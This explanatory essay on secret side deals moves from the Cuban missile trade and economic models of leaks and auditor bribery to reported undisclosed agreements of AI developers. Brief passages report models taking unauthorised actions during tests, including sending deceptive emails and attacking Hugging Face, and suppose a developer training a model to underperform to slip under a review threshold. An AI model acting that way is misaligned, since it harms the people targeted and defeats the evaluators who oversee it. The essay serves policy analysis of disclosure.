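The Kennedy administration had a good reason for secrecy that weekend. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, published in translation by the National Security Archive, Robert Kennedy told him that NATO had formally decided to put the missiles in Turkey, and that announcing their removal without consulting it would tear the alliance apart. He asked for four or five months to go through NATO's procedures. *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by Burr and Nuti, reports that the American ambassador in Turkey had also warned that the Turks must not think Washington was trading away their interests to appease an enemy. Public bargaining would have taken time, and a missile crew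 in Cuba had shot down an American plane that same day.

The Kennedys also had a personal motive. When Khrushchev tried to confirm the trade in writing, Robert Kennedy returned the letter and told Dobrynin that such a document could do "irreparable harm to my political career" if it surfaced, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). The CIA's *Photo Gap Delayed Discovery* notes that the administration could always deny an oral assurance, but its files contained proof of a five-week gap in spy flights over Cuba, which was also embarrassing.

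When the Jupiter missiles were removed in 1963, the State Department told its embassies not to help journalists photograph the dismantling. But it advised against stopping anyone from photographing the trucks, because that would have created too much "mystery" (National Security Archive).

Keeping the secret required a good deal of lying. President Kennedy told his three living predecessors that he had made no trade, and his secretaries of state and defence told Congress the same. Kennedy also secretly edited a magazine article that accused Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich", meaning a surrender to threats. Stevenson had been the first adviser to urge Kennedy to consider the trade he then made.

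Less visibly, the secrecy also misled people inside the US government. About two weeks after the crisis, Pentagon analysts who didn't know about the trade wrote a study of the crisis's lessons. They concluded that the Soviets had backed down because the United States was ready to use serious force, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). An official who believed this might threaten force in a later crisis when a concession would have worked better. Fidel Castro, whose country would have suffered first in a war, learned of the trade only in 1963, when Khrushchev accidentally read him a passage about it from a document.

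Many people suspected the truth anyway. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, reported from Rome in January 1963 that "almost everyone" he had talked to believed there was an agreement. Some had inferred this from the American deadline of 1 April for starting the removals. NATO survived these suspicions, so Robert Kennedy may have exaggerated the danger. Still, an ally can tolerate a suspicion that the US government denies more easily than a public admission.

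The case for secrecy was much weaker once the missiles had gone, yet the insiders kept the secret for another quarter of a century. Robert Kennedy's diary described the trade explicitly. Theodore Sorensen, a former aide to the president, cut that part when he edited the diary for publication in 1969, and he admitted this only in 1989. In Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, former officials acknowledged a private assurance about the missiles but insisted that it could not have been a "deal". Graded disclosure would have served the country better. The president could have told a few leaders of Congress at once and the public a few years later, which would have protected the alliance at the dangerous moment and corrected the Pentagon's mistake. But each extra person he told might have leaked it.

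### How likely a secret is to come out

A simple model shows how much that matters. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a hidden deal is worth S to its parties. The number of people who know about it is n, counting both sides, and each of them independently reveals it with probability q at some point during the deal. Each person stays silent with probability 1 − q, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of discovery is therefore

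p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If discovery cancels the gain and costs the parties F in fines and lost business, their expected gain is (1 − p)S and their expected loss is pF. The penalty deters them when the expected loss is greater than the expected gain, which happens when F is greater than S(1 − p)/p.

With q = 2% and S = $100 million, the results are:

| People who know | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed to deter the deal |
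|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | $2,425 million |
| 5 | 9.6% | $941 million |
| 9 | 16.6% | $501 million |
| 50 | 64% | $57 million |

A moderate penalty is enough to deter a secret deal that fifty people know about, but if only five people know, the penalty would have to be large enough to bankrupt many companies. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would do little in either case unless the developer also lost customers. Laws that protect whistleblowers raise q instead of the penalty. Doubling q to 4% would cut the penalty needed for five insiders to about $442 million.

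The model makes deterrence look too easy because it assumes that the deal is discovered early enough to cancel the gain. If the bank's six months of sole access are already over when the deal is discovered, the parties keep the $100 million. To deter the deal, the penalty must then exceed S/p, which is about $157 million with fifty insiders and just over $1 billion with five.

How long people have to keep quiet also matters. Burr and Nuti count nine American officials who knew about the promise to remove the Turkish missiles. One of them, Kennedy's national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, wrote in 1988 that "there was no leak". If each official had had a 2% chance of talking every year, all nine would have had less than a 1% chance of staying silent from 1962 to 1988, and even four would have had only about a 12% chance. So these officials were probably much more discreet than that. Moscow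 also had a reason for discretion at first, because the Americans had warned that any Soviet mention of the promise would cancel it. That reason no longer applied once the missiles were gone, and Khrushchev described the trade in memoirs published in 1974.

#### People don't leak independently

The independence assumption overlooks the ties between insiders. Robert Kennedy's diary would have revealed the trade, but Sorensen, another insider, edited it out. Colleagues share loyalties, lawyers and fears, so whatever keeps one of them quiet often keeps the others quiet too.

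Suppose that half of all companies are so close-knit that nobody talks, and that in the other half each insider has a 4% chance of talking. The average is still 2%. With fifty insiders, the chance of discovery is 87% in the talkative companies and zero in the others, or about 44% overall, compared with 64% in the simple model. The penalty needed rises from $57 million to about $130 million. With five insiders, the chance of discovery hardly changes, so the simple model overstates it mainly for large groups.

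Outsiders can also discover a deal without a leak, as the Italians did from the April deadline. If five people know about a deal and there is a separate 20% chance that someone infers it from its effects, the total chance of discovery is about 28%, and the penalty needed falls from $941 million to about $261 million. A six-month exclusive contract is fairly easy to infer because the other banks will notice that a competitor has a tool they can't buy, while a promise to skip a test has fewer visible effects.

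A regulator would also struggle to learn n. Even the people involved in 1962 disagreed about it. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that two or three others knew, Sorensen remembered six people, and Bundy counted nine.

### When AI systems replace the staff

A company normally needs many people to carry out a large agreement. Lawyers draft it, engineers set up the access, accountants record the payments, and any of them might object. If AI systems took over 45 of the 50 jobs, only five people would know, and the penalty needed would rise from $57 million to $941 million. Forethought makes the same point about secret weapons projects, which AI could carry out without workers who might blow the whistle.

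AI systems might report the deal themselves, but a thousand copies of one model would probably be less likely to expose it than a thousand employees, who differ in conscience and circumstances. The copies share the same training, so if one would keep the deal secret, the others probably would too. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the developer has trained a model that reports such deals, and that every copy behaves alike. The chance of discovery through the model is then 2% however many copies work on the deal, and the penalty needed is $4.9 billion. Real copies would see different documents and might behave differently, so together they would count for somewhat more than one employee. The developer also chooses the training, and could try to reduce that 2% to zero.

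Automation may also help investigators by leaving a written record. Robert Kennedy made his promise in a conversation and returned the letter that confirmed it, so an investigator would have needed private records such as his diary or Dobrynin's cable. A manager who tells an AI system to give one bank priority has usually typed the instruction into a computer that can store it. An auditor with access to those records could find the deal even if no person or model reported it, provided the manager couldn't delete them first.

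### Paying an auditor enough to report

An auditor who finds the deal may take a bribe to keep quiet. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem in 1986, in a model where a supervisor may find evidence about a worker and report it to their employer. If the evidence would cost the worker money, he can offer the supervisor part of that money to hide it. The employer can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much to report the evidence as the worker could pay her to hide it.

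In the deal that fifty people know about, the developer gains $100 million and faces a penalty of $57 million. Once an auditor has found the contract, her report would cost the developer both the gain and the penalty, so it would pay up to $157 million for her silence. Some of that money would be lost, because the developer might have to disguise the payments as consulting fees and pay people to help. If 40% is lost, about $94 million can reach her, and the regulator must offer her at least that much to report.

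Raising the penalty makes this harder, because the developer will pay more to avoid it. A $57 million fine wouldn't cover the $94 million reward. With the same 40% loss, the fine covers the reward only once both reach $150 million. Few governments would pay an auditor that much. They could instead make bribes more wasteful, for instance by checking auditors' finances, or send two auditors who work separately. With two auditors, the developer would have to bribe both, so a reward of $47 million each would be enough, although the regulator would pay twice if both reported.

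A bribe can also take the form of legal business. If an audit firm makes $5 million a year from other work for the developer and expects to lose that work by reporting, staying silent is worth about $50 million to the firm at a 10% discount rate. This is a strong argument for banning such side business, as the evaluators' open letter proposed.

The developer might prefer to pay the auditor not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model. They find that the employer can ignore it when monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Otherwise it can matter, because an auditor who doesn't look also saves the cost of the search. If a search costs her $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding the contract, the reward in the example has to rise from about $94 million to $99 million.

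Large rewards could tempt an auditor to invent evidence. Tirole's model rules this out because its supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. In practice, a regulator should pay only for evidence it can check, such as a signed contract or a record of payments.

### Why buyers distrust a secretive seller

Secrecy can also hurt the developer that relies on it. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) mainly examines why companies merge with their customers. Part of its explanation is that a supplier selling to two competing firms can't convincingly promise to restrict its sales if it can make secret offers.

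Suppose only one developer has a model that can run a savings adviser, and two banks want to offer it. If the banks together sell Q million subscriptions, customers will pay 12 − Q dollars for each. Assume running the service costs nothing. The most profitable total is then 6 million subscriptions at $6 each, which brings in $36 million. The developer would like to sell all 6 million licences to one bank for $36 million and promise to sell none to the other.

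But after the first bank has paid, the developer can secretly sell 3 million licences to the bank's rival. There are now 9 million subscriptions, so the price falls to $3. The rival earns $9 million, so the developer can charge it nearly that much for the licences. The first bank, which paid $36 million, earns only $18 million. A sensible bank expects this and refuses the original offer.

Selling 3 million licences to each bank for $18 million doesn't work either. The developer could secretly sell one of them an extra 1.5 million, which would raise that bank's revenue to $20.25 million and cut the other's to $13.5 million. The developer stops gaining from secret sales only when each bank has 4 million licences and the price is $4. Each bank will then pay $16 million, so the developer earns $32 million instead of $36 million.

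The bank's customers are better off, because they pay $4 instead of $6. So the public doesn't lose when the developer does, and forcing the developer to publish its offers could even raise prices by making its promises of exclusivity believable.

Hart and Tirole explain why a contract may not solve the problem. The first bank may be unable to see what the developer sells to others, and a third company could buy licences and pass them on to the rival. Courts may also refuse to enforce exclusive contracts they think will shut out competitors. If the developer and the first bank merged, they would share profits, and the developer would no longer gain by undercutting the bank. A developer that can't make believable promises therefore has a reason to tie itself more closely to one large customer, which could leave the other banks worse off than an ordinary contract would.

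The problem matters less when several developers have equally good models, because the second bank could buy from another developer and exclusivity would be worth little. It matters most for a capability that only one developer has, such as the flaw-finding model.

The first bank could protect itself by paying monthly and stopping when the price fell. It might also trust a developer that needed its business for years to come. The simplest protection is a public offer, but the developer in the equal-access example can't make one without revealing that it has broken its promise to everyone else. It can only sell the exclusive right secretly, to a buyer who knows that it makes secret deals.

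## Undisclosed agreements of frontier developers, and how they came out

The example of the bank with six months of sole access is invented, but frontier developers have made real agreements that the public couldn't read. Most of these look like ordinary confidential contracts, which companies rarely publish. Hidden terms are a secret side deal only when they change a commitment that other people rely on, and outsiders can seldom prove that without the text. Several well-known claims about such terms still depend on an anonymous source or a disputed document.

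### Microsoft and OpenAI

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI* later reported OpenAI's explanation that its nonprofit board would decide when it had built AGI, and that Microsoft's licence wouldn't cover it. People who relied on these statements would have expected the board to withhold AGI from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

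The 36-page contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It used the charter's definition of AGI, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A later, undisclosed agreement from 2023 reportedly used a different test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Information reported this in December 2024, based on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, and Willison (2026) quotes the report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

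The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI added a definition of "Sufficient AGI" to the original clause when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits, which were $92 billion for Microsoft at the time. The AI didn't need to have earned the money, but Microsoft had to approve the method for working out whether it could.

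This profit test and the charter's definition of AGI can easily conflict. If OpenAI built a system that could do most jobs, but three competitors built equally good ones in the same month, price cuts might keep the system's potential profits far below $100 billion. OpenAI would then have AGI under its charter but not under the profit test. A system that was very good at selling advertisements might pass the profit test without being able to do most jobs.

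If the reports are right, the profit test may well have been a secret side deal. OpenAI had told the public that its board would decide when it had reached AGI, while privately giving Microsoft, the investor with the most to lose, a say in the method. But the reports differ on how the test worked. In the account Willison quotes, profit alone determined whether OpenAI had AGI. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a system also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The account of "Sufficient AGI" suggests instead that the test gave the board an extra ground for ending Microsoft's exclusive rights, in which case OpenAI might still have kept its promise that the board would decide.

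The companies' later announcements help to check two other reported terms. One source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. This seems doubtful, because Microsoft (2025) announced in October that its rights "now include models post-AGI", which suggests that they hadn't before. The Wall Street Journal reported that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. This seems more credible, because Microsoft said in the same announcement that it "can now" pursue AGI independently.

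#### From a board to a panel to a date

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone that the company had achieved AGI, because an independent panel had to verify its declaration. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided. If the panel confirmed the declaration, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would end. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030.

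Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use, and put the reported revenue share at roughly 20%. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, according to the technology news site GeekWire. An unnamed panel applying an unpublished definition could therefore have ended payments of about $4 billion a year.

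In February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement, *Continuing Microsoft partnership*, to reassure people that their existing terms hadn't changed. Willison quotes it as saying that the contractual definition of AGI remained the same. Outsiders couldn't tell what had remained the same, because the companies' announcements had never set out that definition.

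Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft, conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

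The companies' own pages support that conclusion for the payments, since a fixed date has replaced AGI as the end point. They leave some doubt about the rights to the research methods, because Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention those rights, AGI or the panel. The panel may still have one thing to decide, or it may no longer exist.

The largest change to OpenAI's public promise was disclosed. For years OpenAI had said that Microsoft's licence would exclude AGI. The companies ended that exclusion in October 2025, in one item of a list of new terms. A careful reader of the list could object, but only after the companies had signed.

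#### What the Musk lawsuit added

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, has sued it and Microsoft, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In early 2026 GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them newly public exhibits in the case. Musk's side selected the exhibits to support his claims, so they may leave out evidence that helps the defendants.

OpenAI had presented its company as controlled by a nonprofit. But after Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, merge or dissolve, among other things, according to an internal memo from that June that GeekWire reported on. Such decisions needed a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any such decision alone.

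Microsoft could still use that power six years later. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the approval rights covered OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation in 2025. A large investment led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree on terms with Microsoft quickly. The attorneys general were also bargaining over the conversion on the public's behalf.

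Microsoft also invested up to $2 billion more in March 2021, and the companies kept the deal's existence secret until January 2023. Private companies often don't announce investments, and nothing in GeekWire's account suggests that OpenAI had promised to announce this one. But the deal was relevant to anyone judging OpenAI's independence. Five months before the deal, Microsoft's executives had discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI.

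Some of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI didn't depend on an agreement. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he discussed possible new directors with Microsoft by text message. Microsoft had no seat on the board and had said publicly that it didn't want one, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered "No" to one candidate, and its technology chief gave a "strong no" to an unnamed person. A law requiring developers to publish their contracts would not have exposed this, because Altman was asking for the opinion of a company he depended on rather than following a contract.

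### The Pentagon's contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The announcement said the companies would develop AI systems to carry out tasks for "a variety of mission areas" but gave no contract terms (CDAO, 2025).

The Intercept, an investigative news site, sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, and described them in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Anthropic, Google and xAI didn't comment.

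The contracts cover much more than the sale of software. The Pentagon may brief the companies on its missions, the threats it faces and its plans for AI. In return, the companies tell it how their models perform, take part in crisis simulations and comment on its AI strategy. They also forecast the risks of their future models to help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise". One stated aim is to refine frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

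These terms give the four developers a regular hearing on military AI policy. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they forecast the risks of their own products. The Pentagon needs to learn about unreleased models from the people who build them, but it could also ask independent evaluators. Legislators could more easily insist on that if they knew about the arrangement.

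The 2025 contracts with OpenAI and Google, at least, appear to be ordinary confidential agreements rather than side deals, because neither company still had a general promise against military work that the contracts could break. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a similar commitment on weapons and surveillance in 2025.

OpenAI's later contract is harder to judge, because it overlaps with specific public promises. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks. The next day it published a defence of the deal, saying that the signed agreement rules out using the models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept argues that the deal allows any use the government considers legal. The contract's "System Oversight" section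 might help to settle the disagreement, but the government redacted all of it in the released copy.

None of the released Google or xAI documents has an oversight section. This is weak evidence that their terms are looser, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks.

Even a developer that knows all the terms of its military contract may be unable to tell whether the military follows them. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. A promise about how the military will use a model therefore needs both a public contract and a way to check that the military keeps the promise.

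#### The clause on refusals

The most disputed term concerns how often a military model may refuse a request. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, a contract document labelled "P00003" required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", which it defined as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

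OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesman said that the document appeared to be a Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the final agreement doesn't contain it.

The government changed its account of the document. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that it was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that confirmation. A Pentagon official then suggested that the document might be a draft, but couldn't explain why the Pentagon had released it. Days after that, the lawyer said the document wasn't the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no definite date.

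There is evidence for both accounts. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, none of the pages it received was marked as a draft, and the government's lawyer had initially confirmed the document. But agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and a draft and a final version could both carry the label P00003, so the signatures of 6 February don't prove that the parties signed this wording.

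OpenAI denies ever agreeing to such language, whereas the Pentagon's spokesman denied only that the phrase is in any "active" contract. If the February version contained the phrase and a later version removed it, the Pentagon's statement would be true and OpenAI's false. The contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted the text beneath it. The correct version of P00003 would show who is right about the earlier contract.

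OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the clause. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. The phrase could also mean something milder, since the public version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for drone strikes, which would make it useless to an officer whose job includes choosing targets. The phrase doesn't specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove, and a model could help with lawful targeting while still refusing to read Americans' private messages.

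The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, and both of its articles disclose this. The lawsuit gives it a possible motive to be hard on the company, though it printed the denials at length.

#### Eight later agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks. They were SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that hadn't yet released a model. The Pentagon said the agreements allowed "lawful operational use" but disclosed almost no other terms.

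On 6 July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked the defence secretary for the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July, in unclassified form as far as practicable. She had already written in March, and complained that the Pentagon had given no details despite earlier requests from Congress. She also asked whether the eight companies have identical terms, whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February, and what limits apply to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

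One of her questions is whether the Pentagon offered any of the eight companies narrower terms that it hadn't offered Anthropic in February. If it did, its treatment of Anthropic would look more like punishment. If all eight accepted terms that Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could more plausibly say it was applying one standard.

Warren also wants to see the changes that each side proposed during the negotiations. There is more reason to keep drafts private than final terms, but the argument over P00003 is largely about whether one document is a draft. Members of Congress could resolve it by privately comparing the drafts with the signed contract, without publishing either side's rejected offers.

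### The White House review framework

The White House's framework for reviewing frontier models was only partly secret. The public knew that companies had accepted it on 4 August 2026, but the administration withheld the text, including the thresholds that decide which models the framework covers.

A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies at the White House that day. Smaller developers therefore heard about rules for their market from their largest competitors or the press.

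The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present a national security risk, but Nolan's source said officials hadn't clearly defined either term. If so, publication wouldn't entirely remove the uncertainty, because even the companies at the briefing didn't have clear definitions.

Under one reported term, developers would keep a model in a high-security environment during a review of up to 30 days, log all access to it and limit their own employees' use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests of an unreleased model, so a month of restricted use could prevent harm. But a developer could drop a voluntary promise that no outsider has read. If it submitted a model for five days instead of 30, the public wouldn't know the review had been shortened.

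There are security reasons to withhold some of this. President Trump's June order allowed officials to classify the process for deciding which models the framework covers. Suppose officials review any model that finds at least 50 of 100 hidden software flaws. A developer that knew the threshold could train its model to find only 49, and one that knew the flaws could train it to miss them. The list of trusted partners would also help thieves, because each partner may have early access to a powerful model.

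These reasons apply to only part of the document. Officials could publish the length of the review, the limits on employees and the standards for becoming a trusted partner while keeping the test secret. A small company could then apply to be a partner, and a legislator could ask why the review lasts 30 days. That would meet much of the demand from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other critics.

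The text was still secret on 10 September. Later that month the administration released the terms of the White House accord, a different voluntary agreement with several of the same companies, so such agreements evidently don't have to be secret.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The public knew that safety researchers were leaving OpenAI, but did not learn the terms of their departure until May 2024. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some made up most of their wealth.

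The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this in Vox, with the help of former employees and leaked documents. Kokotajlo, who later warned about training AGI in secret, had refused to sign when he left. Altman acknowledged the provision about shares, but said that he hadn't known about it and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents containing such provisions, some with his signature. OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't enforce the terms and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

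OpenAI admitted the provision and withdrew it, so the secrecy is proven. Whether this was a side deal is less clear, because OpenAI hadn't specifically promised to let former employees speak. But such agreements can protect any other secret that employees know. In the earlier model of leaks, 50 insiders who each have a 2% chance of talking expose a hidden deal 64% of the time. If the threat of losing their shares cut each insider's chance of talking to 0.5%, the risk of exposure would fall to about 22% (1 − 0.995⁵⁰).

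### The testing promises to Britain

In November 2023, at an international summit on AI safety in England, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to test new models before release. The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The British government said in a press release that governments and companies would share a role in testing models before and after deployment.

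No detailed agreement ever appeared. The following April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers still hadn't given Britain's AI safety institute pre-release access to their models. Critics accused the companies of breaking their word, but nobody could cite a written term they had broken.

The simplest explanation may be that no detailed terms existed. Sunak wanted a success to announce, and the companies could agree to "work together" without specifying which models, how much access or how many days in advance. When reporters later asked the companies about the promises, they apparently didn't deny making them. That suggests there was some kind of understanding, though not necessarily one specific enough that a company could violate it.

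The institute now tests leading models. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with key safety filters turned off, Nolan reports. During the tests, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. The people who received the emails have an interest in who agreed to the tests and on what conditions. They could at least learn from a published agreement whether to complain to the institute or the developer.

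### How the routes compare

The table gives approximate times from the agreement to the disclosure of the details described here.

| Agreement | How details came out | Time taken | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's approval rights, 2019 | Lawsuit | More than six years | An internal memo and testimony confirm the rights |
| Microsoft's second investment, 2021 | Voluntary release | 22 months | Proven secrecy, but no broken promise |
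| Profit test for AGI, 2023 | Leak | Up to two years | Credible reports of a side deal; the exact terms are unclear |
| Testing promises to Britain, 2023 | No text released | None released | Detailed terms may never have existed |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Leak | Unclear | Proven secrecy, which OpenAI admitted |
| Four Pentagon contracts, 2025 | Lawsuit | 14 months, with redactions | Mostly ordinary confidentiality |
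| "Minimal refusal rates", 2026 | Lawsuit | Seven months | A proven request; OpenAI denies agreeing to it |
| Eight Pentagon agreements, 2026 | Announcement; a senator requested the terms | Existence announced at once, without full terms | Ordinary confidentiality, unless the terms conflict with public promises |
| White House framework, 2026 | Leaks to reporters | Days, without the text | Proven secrecy about the terms |

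Leaks exposed terms that outsiders wouldn't have known to ask about. Someone could request the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI, but would have had no reason to ask about a category called "Sufficient AGI" in Microsoft's contract. Leaks also made terms public relatively quickly. But readers get only a source's summary of part of a document, so when three accounts of one profit test disagree, they can't check the clause to see which is right.

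Lawsuits produced better evidence, including documents and sworn testimony, but they depended on somebody with a reason to sue and the money to continue. Musk wanted damages, and his lawsuit made his opponents' contracts public. If he had settled early, many of the exhibits might have stayed private. Settlements can also create new secrets, as when SpaceXAI sued Apple for building ChatGPT into its devices and the two companies settled on confidential terms. A Texas federal court refused to let OpenAI see those terms because they weren't relevant to the case against it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

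Legislators can ask the broadest questions. Warren asked the Pentagon to compare eight contracts, which neither a leaker at one company nor a litigant with one opponent could easily do. But a single senator generally can't compel an answer. A committee with the power to demand documents would have a much better chance of getting one, if its majority wanted to use that power.

Voluntary releases were the fastest and easiest to read, since the companies wrote them for the public. They are reliable about the terms they state, because a later dispute would easily expose a false statement. But they omit details, as when Microsoft and OpenAI announced several rounds of new terms without stating which definition of AGI their contract used.

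Agreements sometimes come out through a combination of these routes. OpenAI disclosed its rejection of the clause on refusals only because The Intercept had already obtained a document containing the clause. Reporters can also use an official announcement to check an earlier leak, as with the reported bar on Microsoft's AGI research.

None of these routes would reliably expose the hypothetical contract for six months of sole access. The developer and the bank are private, so a request for government records wouldn't produce their agreement. The other banks could sue, but they would first have to suspect that the agreement existed. A senator would have no particular reason to ask about it, and the parties would be unlikely to announce it. The other banks would have to rely on someone at the developer or the bank disclosing it before the six months ended.

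## Rules that force agreements into the open

The other banks wouldn't have to hope for a leak if a law made the developer report its contract. Several laws already make companies and governments report agreements they would rather keep private. Two of these laws have nothing to do with AI developers, but they have existed long enough for people to find ways around them.

### Settlements between drug companies

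A company that wants to sell a cheap copy of a patented drug in the United States often has to defeat the patent in court first. The patent's owner may prefer to settle by giving the challenger something valuable to stay off the market. Both companies can gain from this at patients' expense.

Since 2003 the Medicare Modernization Act has therefore required both companies to file such settlements with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce competition law. They must file within ten business days, but needn't include contracts that concern only routine matters such as packaging or raw materials. They must also file a written description of anything they agreed on without writing it down. Officials generally can't publish the filings. The law set a penalty of up to $11,000 for each day of a violation.

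In 2006 Bristol-Myers Squibb tried to get round this rule. Its patent on Plavix, a blood thinner, ran until November 2011, and Apotex, a Canadian company, was challenging it. In March the two companies filed a settlement that let Apotex start selling its copy in September 2011. Bristol-Myers promised not to sell a cheap unbranded version of its own for the first six months, so Apotex would have had the only unbranded version on the market. Bristol-Myers also needed a favourable opinion from the FTC under a 2003 order, which came after the FTC accused it of paying another competitor $72.5 million to drop a patent challenge. The FTC's staff objected to the six-month promise.

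According to the FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties* (2009), the companies met on 12 May and discussed how the FTC wouldn't approve the promise in writing. A Bristol-Myers executive then led Apotex to believe that his company would keep it anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Bristol-Myers pleads guilty in Plavix case* reported that he also implied the chief executive shared his views. On 30 May Bristol-Myers filed a revised settlement without the promise.

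Apotex, which also had to file the settlement, exposed the secret six days later when its cover letter mentioned that Bristol-Myers had made oral representations beyond the text. The FTC's staff asked Bristol-Myers to declare under penalty of perjury that the text was the whole agreement. Bristol-Myers did so, but Apotex then filed a declaration that contradicted it. The FTC alerted the Justice Department, and in June 2007 Bristol-Myers pleaded guilty to two counts of making false statements and agreed to pay $1 million.

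In 2009 Bristol-Myers paid a further $2.1 million, the most the law allowed, in what the FTC called its first case under the 2003 reporting rule. The maximum was low because the penalty depended only on how long the violations lasted. The FTC counted 94 days, from the filing on 30 May to 31 August 2006, and two violations at $11,000 a day come to about $2.07 million. Bristol-Myers also paid the states $1.1 million, according to the Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers Squibb settles FTC Plavix probe*. In all, it paid about a tenth of the $40 million or more that it and its partner Sanofi had agreed to pay Apotex under the settlement. Bristol-Myers also lost the deal, because state attorneys general refused to approve it and Apotex launched its copy in August 2006.

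Bristol-Myers could leave the promise out of its own filing but couldn't control what Apotex filed, which is a good reason to require both parties to report. That requirement doesn't guarantee disclosure, since Apotex may have wanted the promise on record only in case Bristol-Myers broke it. The bank in the equal-access example would have less reason to be frank, because it has a written contract and six months of profit to protect.

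The 2003 law covers only drugs. A similar law for AI would have to cover informal understandings as well as contracts, because Bristol-Myers accepted responsibility for its executive's conduct but still denied there had been a side agreement.

### American agreements with other governments

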